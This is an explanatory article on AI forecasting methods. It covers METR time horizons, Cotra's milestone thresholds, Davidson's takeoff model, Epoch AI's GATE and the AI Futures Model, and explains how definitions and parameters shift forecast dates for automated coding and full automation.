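# Forecasting with AI capability milestones, and judging where the models stop being reliable

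## What a milestone model is and what its milestones measure

In AI forecasting, a milestone model predicts when AI will reach defined stages of capability or economic effect. A stage might be AI doing all the programming at a leading AI company, machines running the chip industry without people, or AI earning most of the world's income.

Forecasters use such stages partly because the more familiar target, artificial general intelligence (AGI), has no agreed meaning. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball claimed that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the AI evaluation organisation METR, disagreed in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

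AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces milestone forecasting to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 compared the speed of computers with an estimate of the brain's and forecast human-level AI for 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. His forecast had the main parts of a modern one: a measurable quantity (operations per second), a rate of growth, and a threshold (the brain's estimated speed). Later models add a rule for getting from one milestone to the next.

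### The basic calculation

Suppose a quantity doubles at a steady pace. After t months it stands at its present level times 2 to the power of (t / doubling time). Setting that equal to the threshold and solving for t gives the formula underneath most trend forecasts:

time to milestone = doubling time × log2(threshold / present level)

In an invented example, an AI can do tasks that take a person 4 hours, that length doubles every 6 months, and the milestone is 128 hours. The milestone is 32 times the present level, or five doublings away, so the forecast is 30 months. If the present level is really 2 hours, the milestone arrives one doubling, or 6 months, later. If the doubling time is really 9 months, the milestone arrives in 45 months. An error in the present level or the threshold adds a fixed delay, while the delay from an error in the doubling time grows with the distance to the milestone.

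The model can also include a second milestone three doublings beyond the first, at 1,024 hours. On the same trend, AI reaches it in month 48. If a modeller assumes that AI at the first milestone speeds up AI research enough to cut the doubling time to 3 months, AI reaches the second in month 39. That assumption is called the linking rule. Forecasters call the passage from one milestone to a much higher one a takeoff, but the term means little unless they name both milestones.

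The doubling time may also shrink with each doubling, which makes the trend superexponential. If the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, five doublings take about 25 months instead of 30. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 60 months, so beyond some point, raising the threshold hardly changes the forecast date.

The arithmetic does not guarantee that a trend will hold. Each model has a domain of validity, the range of inputs and outputs within which its assumptions should hold. Many forecasters therefore publish an all-things-considered forecast beside the model's output, giving their own probabilities after adjusting for what the model omits. In December 2025, the model used by Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly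 to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. Such adjustments help if they improve calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match how often such events occur.

### What forecasters measure

The most widely used measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the AI on the same tasks and fits a curve of the AI's chance of success against the human time. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

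A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, which the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success can differ widely between tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at around a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest. A long task must also be a connected piece of work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks rather than as a single thousand-hour task.

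The 2025 paper put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate on a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. For a milestone five doublings away, the change of test set alone makes the forecast date almost six months earlier. Estimates for a single model are much less certain. A note on the method's limits by one of the paper's main authors at METR (2026) cites a horizon for Claude Opus 4.5 of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That interval spans about three and a half doublings, or fifteen months at the 131-day pace. The author therefore relies mainly on the slope across many models, whose horizons span several orders of magnitude, and very little on the exact figure for any one of them.

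Effective compute is an input measure, equal to the computation used to train a model multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A company that trains with ten times as much computation, using methods that need a third as much for the same result, has raised its effective compute thirtyfold, or by about one and a half orders of magnitude. As the AI Futures Project pointed out in August 2026, nobody can say how much computation an algorithm saves without first choosing a measure of capability, so effective compute always depends on some benchmark or index. The group also increasingly doubts that one number for training computation can determine what a model can do.

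Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers; 2x means twice as fast. Since 1x means no gain, modellers extrapolate uplift minus 1, so going from 1.5x to 2x counts as a doubling. The AI Futures Project now prefers to use uplift for forecasting when its Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI good enough at coding that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The project finds it easier to guess the uplift such an AI implies than the time horizon, although time horizon is easier to measure.

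### From tasks to GDP

The usual sequence of milestones is the tasks that AI can do, the share of work it could take over, the share it does take over, the full automation of AI research, the full automation of the economy, and AI's share of GDP. Each later milestone depends on facts that the one before it doesn't establish, so a single trend isn't enough to measure progress through the whole sequence.

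The automatable share is the fraction of tasks that AI could do at acceptable quality and cost, whether or not anyone uses it for them. A time horizon can't be converted into this share. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work whose success a computer can check. When METR applied the method to visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. Some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and METR has too few tasks to estimate horizons at 99% or above. METR also notes that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an AI that needs human help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure will take a person longer to fix.

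The automated share is the fraction of tasks that AI does in practice. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, discusses GDPval in *How close is AI to taking my job?*, from early 2026. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark of realistic tasks from many occupations in the US economy. GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on it, but the economic effects of AI remained muted. Epoch AI attributes this mismatch at least partly to the benchmark. Slow adoption may therefore not be the whole explanation, because the automatable share may have been smaller than the scores suggested.

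Adoption can still lag behind capability. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives an example in his debate with Cotra, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (Cotra and Lee). He once visited a company whose sidewalk robots delivered lunches and seemed to work well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. Six years later, the company is much bigger, but the robots are not everywhere. He suspects that reliability problems, repairs and thin margins have slowed their spread.

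Judging how close AI research is to full automation requires evidence about research itself. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt estimated that in March 2026 the best public models had a 50% horizon of between a month and several years on programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. That is around twenty times the horizon on METR's tasks. He did not conclude that AI research was nearly automated, because little of it consists of such tasks. Experiments are hard to check, and choosing and interpreting them takes judgement, which he found AIs were poor at and improving in more slowly. To estimate a research speed-up from a horizon, METR's author would want records of how people working with AI divide their time between prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand.

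Full automation of the economy includes physical work, which software benchmarks don't measure. Cotra and Lee disagree about when to expect "self-sufficient AI", meaning machines that could keep maintaining themselves and growing in number if every human died. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee's median is 50 years, and he gives it less than a 10% chance within 20. His estimate rests on doubts about the dexterity of robot hands, the cost of repairing robots, and the unwritten knowledge of people who run particular machines in particular factories, not on a low opinion of AI's reasoning. Cotra thinks robots are limited more by their software than by their hardware, so general progress in AI would carry over to robotics.

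The simplest approach to a GDP milestone is to extrapolate AI revenue. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project took the leading AI companies' revenue of about $20 billion a year, assumed it would keep growing 4.1-fold annually, and projected that it would reach $100 trillion, most of world GDP, around the end of 2031. By the basic formula, this 5,000-fold increase takes 12.3 doublings of just under six months each. The group gives the result some weight but also calls the idea a little silly, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off. Much depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work replaces another. If it is below 1, the scarce kind limits output, and AI could do most tasks while people collect most of the income from the few that remain.

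### How definitions move dates

Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence in 2026 that changing the definition of powerful AI can easily double or triple the median forecast if "your timelines are in the few-year range". Under the formula, a definition 32 times as demanding adds five doublings, which doubles the wait for a milestone five doublings away but lengthens it by only a quarter for one twenty doublings away.

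Her own scheme defines milestones by what would happen if all the humans in a sector stopped work. In farming, output would fall to zero, because tractors and harvesters would sit idle. Losing those machines instead would probably cut yields by well over 90%. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

Adequacy is the first point at which AIs could keep output above zero without humans, though losing the humans might still be catastrophic. At parity, losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the humans, though humans may still be better at many parts of the work. At supremacy, output would rise if the humans left. Chess has already reached supremacy, since adding a human partner to a chess program would reduce the number of games won per dollar.

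Cotra applies the three thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which gives six milestones. AI production, in her usage, covers everything that goes into making and running AI systems, including chip factories, the makers of their equipment, and power plants. The table lists her expectations, with the two medians as Redwood Research reports them.

| Threshold | AI research | AI production |
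|---|---|---|
| Adequacy: output above zero without humans | Within a couple of years, perhaps already passed | After research supremacy |
| Parity: losing the AIs hurts more than losing the humans | Median early 2030 | Median mid-2032 |
| Supremacy: output rises without humans | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

She states explicitly how her milestones are linked. She allows only a year from research parity to supremacy because parity would in effect put millions of researchers to work on AI instead of thousands. The resulting systems would learn new skills, including physical ones, from far less data, and production would then depend mainly on building enough robots and other machinery. Someone who shares Lee's doubts could accept the whole research column and reject the production column.

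AIs may also reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra guessed that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck within weeks, but she was not sure. No company would run that experiment when its AIs could barely cope.

In Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, she gave "full automation of AI R&D" a 10% chance by the end of the year. She used a different definition there, under which the leading company could fire its whole technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. She called the 25% figure "pretty arbitrary" and later placed this milestone somewhat beyond parity. But a company could meet this definition before reaching parity, for example if it would slow by 10% without AIs and by 20% without humans. Greenblatt defines full automation more strictly, as a slowdown of about 5%. He gives that a 26% chance by the end of 2028, only slightly below his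 30% for parity.

Other changes of wording have shifted forecasts far more. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited by the AI Futures Project, gave a median date of 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so automating every occupation looks like the easier condition, and its 69-year later date can hardly reflect a view about technology.

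A single model's threshold can also change. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he requires of an Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With his doubling time of four months, the simple formula then gives a date about six months earlier, even though the measured trend hasn't changed.

Even with the definitions settled, the gap between the median dates of two milestones can differ from the median time between them. Cotra's median dates for research parity and production parity are about two and a half years apart, but her median for the interval could well be shorter. Each stage has some chance of taking very long, and these possible delays add up in the date of the later milestone and push its median back. For example, Greenblatt's median dates for research parity and for an AI that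 matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive work are about 3.5 years apart, but his median for the time between them is about 1.75 years if parity comes before 2035.

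## Modelling the whole path from computing power to a fully automated economy

People who build structural models object that extending a trend line takes its growth rate as given, even though that rate has causes and AI is becoming one of them. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a loop in which more computing power and better algorithms let AI do more tasks, automation raises economic output, and part of the extra output pays for more chips and research. A line fitted to years in which AI contributed little to this loop will rise too slowly once AI contributes a lot. It will also miss limits, such as the point where AI training can't take a larger share of the world's chips.

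A structural model gives each link in the path its own equation. It calculates the growth rate instead of assuming it, and anyone who doubts a link can change that equation and see how far the forecast date moves. But the model needs a long list of parameters, many of which nobody has measured.

### Where the compute requirement came from

These models need an estimate of how much computation it takes to train an AI that can do everything. The usual estimate goes back to Cotra (2020), *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where TAI means transformative AI, or roughly human-level AI. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra treated computing power as the key bottleneck. This let her ask when someone will be able to carry out a large enough training run, which is a more concrete question than when TAI will arrive.

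She estimated the size of that run from biological comparisons, including the human brain and evolution. She estimated that a person's brain performs about 10^24 FLOP (floating-point operations, single steps of arithmetic) in the first 30 years of life. Her central estimate for training the AI was far higher, around 10^36.5 FLOP, with a plausible range from about 10^33 to 10^41. She left a 10% chance that all her comparisons were much too low. After she added projections of spending, chip prices and algorithms, her median date was 2050. *Biological Anchors*, a review of the report and of Eliezer Yudkowsky's dispute with it, gives her chance of transformative AI by 2031 as 10%.

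A range of eight orders of magnitude is too wide to fix a date. *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* agrees with most of the specific complaints about the method but defends it as a way to set bounds. The later models require a single threshold, however, so they use a value from the middle of the range to pinpoint a date.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, modelled this path in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). He asks how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate 100%, a period he calls takeoff. He weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so 20% means the tasks that earned a fifth of the pay for cognitive work that year, regardless of how many hours they took. Epoch AI's *An Interactive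 Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets anyone run the model online with their own numbers.

"Readily" here means that organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. Davidson's percentage is therefore the share that could be automated. His model also treats it as the share that has been automated, because it includes no delay between training an AI and putting it to work, though it does allow a year for new chip designs to reach production. Davidson defends leaving out this delay for AI research, where he expects adoption to be fast and where its speed matters most to his result.

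The calculation begins with effective compute:

effective compute = spending on training × computation per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

A curve then converts effective compute into the share of tasks AI could do. *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, a post on the draft report, describes capabilities as rising continuously with more computation and better algorithms. In Davidson's central estimate, AI needs two orders of magnitude more effective compute to get from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another four to get from 20% to 100%. He reached these figures by weighing seven kinds of evidence, including how AI's abilities grow with its size in different fields and how animals' behaviour varies with brain size. None of this evidence measures the share of tasks directly. Davidson also made the curve pass quickly through the low percentages, partly so that users could vary the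 size of the gap. He expects the real curve to have a different shape.

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the basic trend formula gives the time to cross the gap. The original model started with growth of about 2.5x a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude. At that rate, the four orders of magnitude from 20% to 100% take about 10 years. They take about 3.7 years at 12x a year, which is closer to the growth AI companies achieved in the years just after the report.

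Yet when Davidson ran the whole model with his own settings, AI reached 20% around 2036 and 100% around 2040. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of the report, gives his estimate of the gap as about three years. The gap is shorter than ten years because growth doesn't stay at 2.5x, and this difference is the model builders' best argument against extending a single line.

Some of the acceleration comes from AI doing part of the work of designing algorithms and chips. This adds to the research effort, which raises algorithmic efficiency and makes computation cheaper. Suppose that research needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, that AI can do its share of them in any quantity, and that people move to the tasks that remain. Most of the gain then comes when research is almost fully automated. When AI does 20% of the tasks, each remaining task gets 1.25 times as many people as before. At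 50% it gets twice as many, at 80% five times and at 99% a hundred times.

But five times the effort doesn't produce five times the progress. People working side by side duplicate one another's work, and they tend to find the easy improvements first. Economists put both effects into one equation:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(−φ) × (research input)^λ

The technical paper for Epoch AI's later model, *GATE* (2025), cites software values of about 0.4 for λ and 0.32 for φ when the input is human researchers. With these values, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by only about a third (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32), and each doubling of efficiency slows progress by about a fifth because the remaining improvements are harder to find. In the example above, AI that does half the research tasks makes progress 1.3 times as fast, and AI that does 80% makes it 1.9 times as fast.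 The value of 0.4 comes from work on the chess program Stockfish, which had by far the best data but is weak evidence about research on general AI.

Growth stays steady when the two effects cancel, which happens when each doubling of research input brings λ/φ doublings of efficiency, or 1.25 with these values. Davidson's model starts from the same ratio for software. Once AI does all the research, this ratio determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, because doubling software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Their extra work speeds up progress by 32% and the harder problems slow it by 20%, so progress is about 6% faster after each doubling. With a ratio below 1, progress would slow down instead. This simple version also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which doesn't double when the number of researchers does.

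The forecast depends heavily on the size of the penalty for working in parallel. A reviewer who presented his criticisms to Davidson, and published them with his encouragement, argued that the penalty should be much larger than the default. That change alone moved the most likely date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. He also pointed out that the formula for effective compute has no term for data. Lawsuits, publishers withdrawing their material and AI-written text on the web could all slow progress without changing any of the formula's three factors. He estimated that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, would add another 20 months of delay.

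AI progress also leads to more investment. Davidson assumes that spending grows at rates the user sets until companies and governments "wake up" to the possibility that AI could earn tens of trillions of dollars a year. They then raise spending as quickly as they can. In the original settings, the share of the world's computing power that goes to the largest training run grows by 55% a year until it reaches 10%, a limit that a trend line would not show. After the share reaches this limit, around 2029, the physical computation in the largest run grows by only about 25% a year until investment picks up.

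### What the 2025 update changed

In early 2025, another forecaster updated two inputs in Davidson's model, which moved the date of full automation from about 2040 to about 2030. The table gives the date for each change alone and for both together.

| Settings | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| Davidson's original settings | 2040 |
| Effective compute grows about 12x a year, not 2.5x | Late 2034 |
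| Full automation takes 2 × 10^32 FLOP, not 10^36 | 2032 |
| Both changes | Late 2028 |

The faster growth has good support. Epoch AI's data showed that the physical computation used in leading training runs grew four to five times a year, while algorithms became about three times as efficient each year. The AI Futures Project agrees that both grew faster than Davidson expected, and reports that updated versions of his model give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

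The lower compute requirement is much more debatable, although by itself it moves the date further. It is based on the AI systems of late 2024 instead of the biological estimate. The update puts the best of these systems at about 10^27 effective FLOP and guesses that they could automate 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. On Davidson's curve, 2.5% lies about 0.6 orders of magnitude above the 1% mark. That leaves 5.4 of the six orders to go, which puts the requirement at roughly 2 × 10^32 effective FLOP.

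So a guess about present automation lowered the requirement by nearly four orders of magnitude. The author put the share at 1% to 10% and said this was hard to ground in evidence. He cited three kinds of evidence. In a METR report from mid-2024, the best models did tasks about as well as a fairly good researcher working for half an hour. On RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering problems, AI matched people who had about four hours. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI disagreed about when AI would automate much of their work but expected programming to be automated first. None of these sources gives the number of tasks in AI research or the fraction AI could do. As a check, the author estimated that a share of 1% would make AI tools worth roughly $500 a month to a researcher, which seemed plausible. He thought the true share could lie outside his range, at 0.25% or 15%.

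Even the 10^27 figure was partly a guess, because companies don't publish the size of their leading models and the author had to infer it from the prices they charged.

A wrong guess about the present share has a limited effect on the forecast if the rest of the curve is right. Full automation needs about 10^33 FLOP if the true share was 1%, and about 3 × 10^31 if it was 10%. That difference amounts to less than a year and a half at growth of 12x a year, or almost four years if growth slows to 2.5x. The size of the gap between 1% and 100% matters more. It is 4.5 orders of magnitude in the update's aggressive scenario and eight in its conservative one. The additional 3.5 orders take more than three years even at 12x, and the new data did not narrow that range.

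With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. The headline date of 2030 is the mean of scenarios the author then built in spreadsheets, because the interactive version made fine adjustments difficult. Most of these scenarios assume slower growth in computing power and algorithms, and their dates run from 2026 to about 2035. The spreadsheets don't contain Davidson's feedback loops, so the author added a speed-up from AI research by hand near the end. He argued that little was lost, since AI barely speeds up progress in the model until it does more than 80% of the research. If so, the feedback that justifies using a structural model has little effect on when full automation arrives in these scenarios, though it has an enormous effect on what happens afterwards.

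### Epoch AI's GATE

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), which Epoch AI released in March 2025, covers more of the economy. "Endogenous" means that the model calculates investment, whereas users of Davidson's model set growth rates by hand. GATE has separate modules for AI development, automation and the wider economy.

The development module turns money into effective compute. Investment buys chips and pays for research on hardware and software. Better software improves every chip already installed, but hardware improvements apply only to new purchases. Chips wear out or become obsolete at 30% a year, and the cost of adding to the stock rises steeply when the expansion is fast. Progress in hardware and software slows as each approaches a ceiling. Halfway to the ceiling on a logarithmic scale, progress is half as fast as it would be without one.

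The research equation has the same form as the one above, but its input is money. GATE assumes that extra spending adds to research effort much less than proportionally, and lowers λ from 0.4 to 0.14. Doubling the spending on software research therefore supports less than half a doubling of efficiency (0.14/0.32 is about 0.44). In GATE's equations, AI speeds up research only by making the economy richer, so there is more to spend on research. The AI Futures Project describes GATE differently, as splitting AI research into tasks that AI takes over one by one, like Davidson's model, but the equations contain no such split.

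The automation module converts effective compute into a share of tasks. It lines up all the tasks in the economy from easiest to hardest for AI and uses a function with three pieces:

- Below a starting point, the automated share stays at its initial value, f0.
- Between the starting point and the full requirement T, the share rises in a straight line with the logarithm of effective compute.
- Above T, it is 100%.

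In symbols, with C for effective compute and G for the number of orders of magnitude between the starting point and T, the rising piece is:

share = f0 + (1 − f0) × (log10 C − log10 T + G) / G

By default, f0 is 10%, T is Cotra's 10^36.5 and G is about 6. The share of tasks automated stays at 10% until effective compute reaches 10^30.5. It then rises by 15 percentage points with each further order of magnitude, reaching 55% at 10^33.5.

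An AI can also make up for a smaller training run by spending more computation on each task, for example by trying many answers. With default settings, this can replace up to two and a half orders of magnitude of training computation, so an AI trained with 10^34 FLOP could in principle do every task. On the hardest tasks, it would need 100,000 times as much computation to run as an AI trained with the full 10^36.5 FLOP.

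*GATE* acknowledges that the evidence for G is weak. It relies on studies that expected AI to be able to automate a substantial share of work within a decade. It equates a decade with five more orders of magnitude of computation on current trends, and sets the start of new automation at that level. The model can then be used to estimate how investment speeds up or delays reaching that level, but the level itself is based on other people's forecasts.

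Once AI can do a task, GATE calculates how many "digital workers" the available computing power can supply. The easiest task takes 10^15 FLOP per worker per year, based loosely on software that reads printed characters. The hardest takes 10^24, based on an estimate of the brain's speed with some allowance for the brain's efficiency. GATE starts with 10^28 FLOP a year for running AI, which is enough for ten trillion workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest, even if AI could do it.

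The economic module combines human and digital workers with capital to produce output. The default elasticity of substitution between tasks is about 0.6, so the tasks that only people can do limit total output. An imaginary planner decides how much of each year's output people should consume and how much should go into chips, hardware research, software research and other capital. The planner also divides computing power between training new models and running existing ones. The planner aims to maximise people's long-run satisfaction from consumption, discounting future satisfaction by 5% a year. Epoch AI's software finds the best plan by starting with a rough one and adjusting every year's decisions together until further changes no longer improve it.

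This planner knows from the start that enough computation will automate everything, so with default settings it immediately puts about 20% of world output into AI, nearly $20 trillion a year. GATE's estimate of actual investment in computing in 2024 was about $200 billion, a hundredth of that. Epoch AI calls the result unrealistic and cites the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when much work would need robots. The planner also has no competitors, so it never loses the benefits of its research to them.

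Users can switch on two corrections. One reduces the apparent return on research, by a factor of eight by default. The other makes the planner unsure whether automation will level off before 100%, but even then the true curve always reaches 100%. GATE can therefore help estimate when full automation would arrive if enough computation guarantees it, but it can't provide evidence that enough computation does guarantee it.

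### Inferring today's automation from spending

Epoch AI inferred GATE's 10% starting share of automated tasks from spending on computing, not from a count of tasks. It fixed the other parameters and looked for the automated share at which the model's spending on computing would match computing's actual share of world output, which had reached about 0.1% by the 2000s. Such a small share of spending can correspond to 10% of tasks because computers do their tasks so cheaply and in such quantity that very little is spent on each one.

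For example, suppose machines do 10% of tasks and supply each one with 1,000 times as much labour as people supply to each of the others. With GATE's default elasticity, if labour on each task is paid what an extra unit of it adds to output, the machines' tasks earn about 0.12% of all payments for labour. That is about 0.08% of output, since part of output goes to capital. Under the same assumptions, spending 0.08% of output on machine labour would therefore imply that machines do 10% of tasks.

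The answer depends heavily on the elasticity. GATE allows values up to about 0.83, at which machine work substitutes more easily for human work and so keeps more of its value when abundant. With that elasticity and the same thousandfold abundance, the same spending would imply that machines do about 0.5% of tasks. The computing power needed to run AI on each task, which determines the abundance, is just as uncertain. GATE's range for the easiest task covers four orders of magnitude.

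The inference also assumes that spending on computing pays for work that people would otherwise do, but much of it pays for games, films and calculations that nobody would have done by hand. The inference leaves out older machines, so a tractor that replaced farm workers doesn't count as automation. And it treats today's spending as the amount the model's economy would choose, although the model's planner would start by spending a hundred times as much on AI. That gap could arise because current spending reflects what computers are useful for now, while the planner is paying for future automation, but the two are hard to separate because investors were already paying for future automation by 2024.

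Epoch AI's second source for the 10% is work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that the tasks in production shifted away from labour by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. That is the net change from all technology over 30 years, so it may match the estimate from computer spending only by coincidence. Epoch AI allows a range of 5% to 20%.

GATE's 10% and the 2.5% in the update of Davidson's model measure different things and are used differently. GATE's figure covers everything computers do in the economy, while the update's covers what the AI of late 2024 could do in AI research. In the update, the present share determines how much computation full automation needs, so a higher share means full automation arrives sooner. In GATE, the present share sets only the height at which the curve begins, and Cotra's estimate determines where it ends.

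With median settings, GATE gives 2034 for AGI, according to the AI Futures Project. Epoch AI reports that even with conservative assumptions about research, the world can build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades. It also finds that the economy grows at 2 to 20 times its recent rate of about 3% a year during automation. Epoch AI advises against reading these results as precise predictions. The model leaves out data and robots, which makes automation look easier than it is, and progress in technologies other than AI, which makes growth look slower.

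Even if GATE included what it now omits, its date for full automation would still depend on a computing requirement of 10^36.5 FLOP, a 2020 estimate based on brains and evolution. The AI Futures Project thinks this general approach has a surprisingly good record, but that benchmark results are now better evidence of how much computation is needed. Its own model keeps the feedback from automated research and replaces the biological requirement with an extrapolation of METR's time horizons.

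## Extending a measured trend to a capability milestone

Each major model adds data to a benchmark trend, so a forecaster can see within months whether the trend still holds, whereas nobody can check a compute requirement estimated from the brain until an AI meets it. The AI Futures Project based its AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, on METR's time horizon, which it considered the best benchmark available for extrapolation.

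The group found that experts disagree widely and that most seem not to have thought much about forecasting AGI, so it relied on a model instead. It adjusts the model's output using its own judgement of the arguments, for example about whether current methods lack something essential, but thinks that extrapolating trends has a better record than intuition alone. Kokotajlo didn't trust the model very much, but there was no other single method he trusted more.

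The model uses METR's trend to set one number, the effective compute at which an Automated Coder arrives. It calculates separately how fast effective compute will grow, so its forecast date is not a simple extension of the trend. Data support only some of the model's 33 parameters, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The first stage covers the automation of coding. The model extends METR's time-horizon trend until the horizon reaches the length required for an Automated Coder. This gives a rough date, which the model then corrects for factors that would change the trend's speed. Limits on chips, energy, investment or recruitment would slow the trend, while AI's contribution to research and superexponential growth in the horizon itself would speed it up.

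In the model, the share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. The elasticity of substitution between coding tasks is about one third, so the tasks AI can't yet do slow the whole project. Coding speed also grows more slowly than coding labour, so a hundred times as much labour working in parallel makes coding only about ten times as fast. Faster coding has limited benefit, because a company also needs computing power to run the experiments it has coded.

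In the second stage, AI automates research taste, the skill of setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. In the December model, a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. AI replaces the researchers it outperforms, so the company's average taste improves slowly while AI outperforms only the weakest researchers, and quickly once everyone relies on AI.

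The length of this stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good AI's research taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how fast that taste improves. Kokotajlo checked this part of the model against his own expectations. In the model's projection with his settings, AI makes coding ten times as fast in May 2030 and by then has the research taste of a median researcher at an AI company, which sounded about right to him.

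In the third stage, AI does all the research and improves itself until it approaches the limits of intelligence. The table gives the model's milestones across the three stages.

| Milestone | Definition in the AI Futures Model |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | AIs working without human coders are as productive as human coders working without AI, using 5% of the company's computing power |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | An Automated Coder that also matches the top human researcher's taste, using 1% of the computing power, so that human researchers are obsolete |
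| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Its lead over the top human researcher is twice the top researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | At least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
| Artificial superintelligence | Its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The first definition is Cotra's parity threshold applied to coding. The two superintelligent systems are defined by leads measured in standard deviations, a unit of spread within a population. If the top researcher is about 3 standard deviations above the median, a Superintelligent AI Researcher is about 9 above it. The model assumes that each further 3 standard deviations multiplies the value of an experiment by the same 3.7, so this AI's taste is roughly 50 times the median researcher's. A survey with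 12 responses gives this assumption some support within the human range, but nobody has observed a researcher 9 standard deviations above the median.

The last two milestones concern general abilities, and the authors describe the step from research ability to general ability as very rough. With Lifland's December 2025 settings, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence in under one year and a 43% chance of doing so in under three.

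### When each doubling takes less time than the last

Research speeds itself up only if AI's research taste improves faster than the remaining problems get harder. To isolate this effect, the AI Futures Project imagines that AI already does all the research and that computing power and coding ability stay fixed. If each doubling of research speed still takes less time than the last, the group calls the result a taste-only singularity.

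The condition uses the same kind of growth equation as GATE. Let m be the number of doublings of research taste that come with each doubling of software efficiency. Let β be the number of doublings of research effort needed to keep up the same pace after each doubling of efficiency. Then:

growth rate of efficiency = constant × efficiency^(m − β)

Growth accelerates when m is greater than β. Since it takes 1/m doublings of efficiency to double research speed, the length of each doubling relative to the one before is:

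b = 2^(β/m − 1)

In the median case, m is 0.248 and β is 0.315. Doubling efficiency improves taste by 19% but raises the effort needed by 24%, so growth slows by almost 5%. Research speed doubles after about four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of research speed takes about 20% longer than the one before. If the first takes six months, the first five take about 45 months in total.

The group's earlier model, built for its April 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, had a b of about 0.7. At that rate, five doublings would take about 17 months, and infinitely many would take 20 months if nothing intervened. In the newer model, 38% of simulations have a b below 1, and 17% have one below 0.7. Takeoff from an Automated Coder to superintelligence can still be fast when b is above 1, because the full model also includes growth in computing power and improvements in coding.

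The newer model also pushed back the date of automated coding itself. With Lifland's median settings, the forecast for a superhuman coder, which is somewhat stronger than an Automated Coder, moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before that point. The old model had implicitly assumed that if AI doubled research speed, the growth rate of software efficiency would double forever, with no allowance for problems getting harder. Revised parameters, lower forecasts of computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments use each added about another year. The authors said that these modelling improvements had changed their views more than new evidence about AI had.

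### Three anchors for the Automated Coder

By April 2026, new evidence had moved the forecasts back towards the present. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's fell to mid-2030. METR's revised task set showed faster growth, and the latest models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024. Both forecasters had put the doubling time of the horizon at 5.5 months, but the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo now used 4 months and Lifland 4.5. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, had also reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion within nine months of its release.

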